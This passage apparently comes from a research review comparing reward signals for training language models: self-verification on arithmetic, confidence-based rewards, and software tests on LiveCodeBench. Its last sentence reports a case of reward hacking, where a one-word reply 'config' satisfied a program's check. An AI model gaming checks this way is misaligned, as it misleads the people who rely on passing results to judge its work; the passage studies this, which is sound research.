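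He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the verifier is the language model itself, so it can make mistakes that a calculator wouldn't. After the recovery, its judgements agreed with the true result only somewhat more than half the time. The wording of the prompt also mattered for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, which learned only with the more detailed of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% to over 80%. The experiment is good evidence that, at least for simple arithmetic, asking a model to check its work gives a better reward than measuring how confidently it wrote, but it doesn't show that the model can replace a real check on harder tasks.

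Software tests are such a check, and they still worked as a reward under settings that ruined confidence rewards. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO with tests finished between 15.3% and 15.6% on LiveCodeBench whether it used 8, 12 or 16 rollouts. With three passes over each batch of rollouts and an adjusted clipping limit, it reached 17.7%, while three passes with token entropy as the reward ended at 8.3%. A program's test results don't depend on the model's confidence. However, tests can miss errors they don't cover, and the one-word reply "config" in Yoon and colleagues' experiment also satisfied a program's check.
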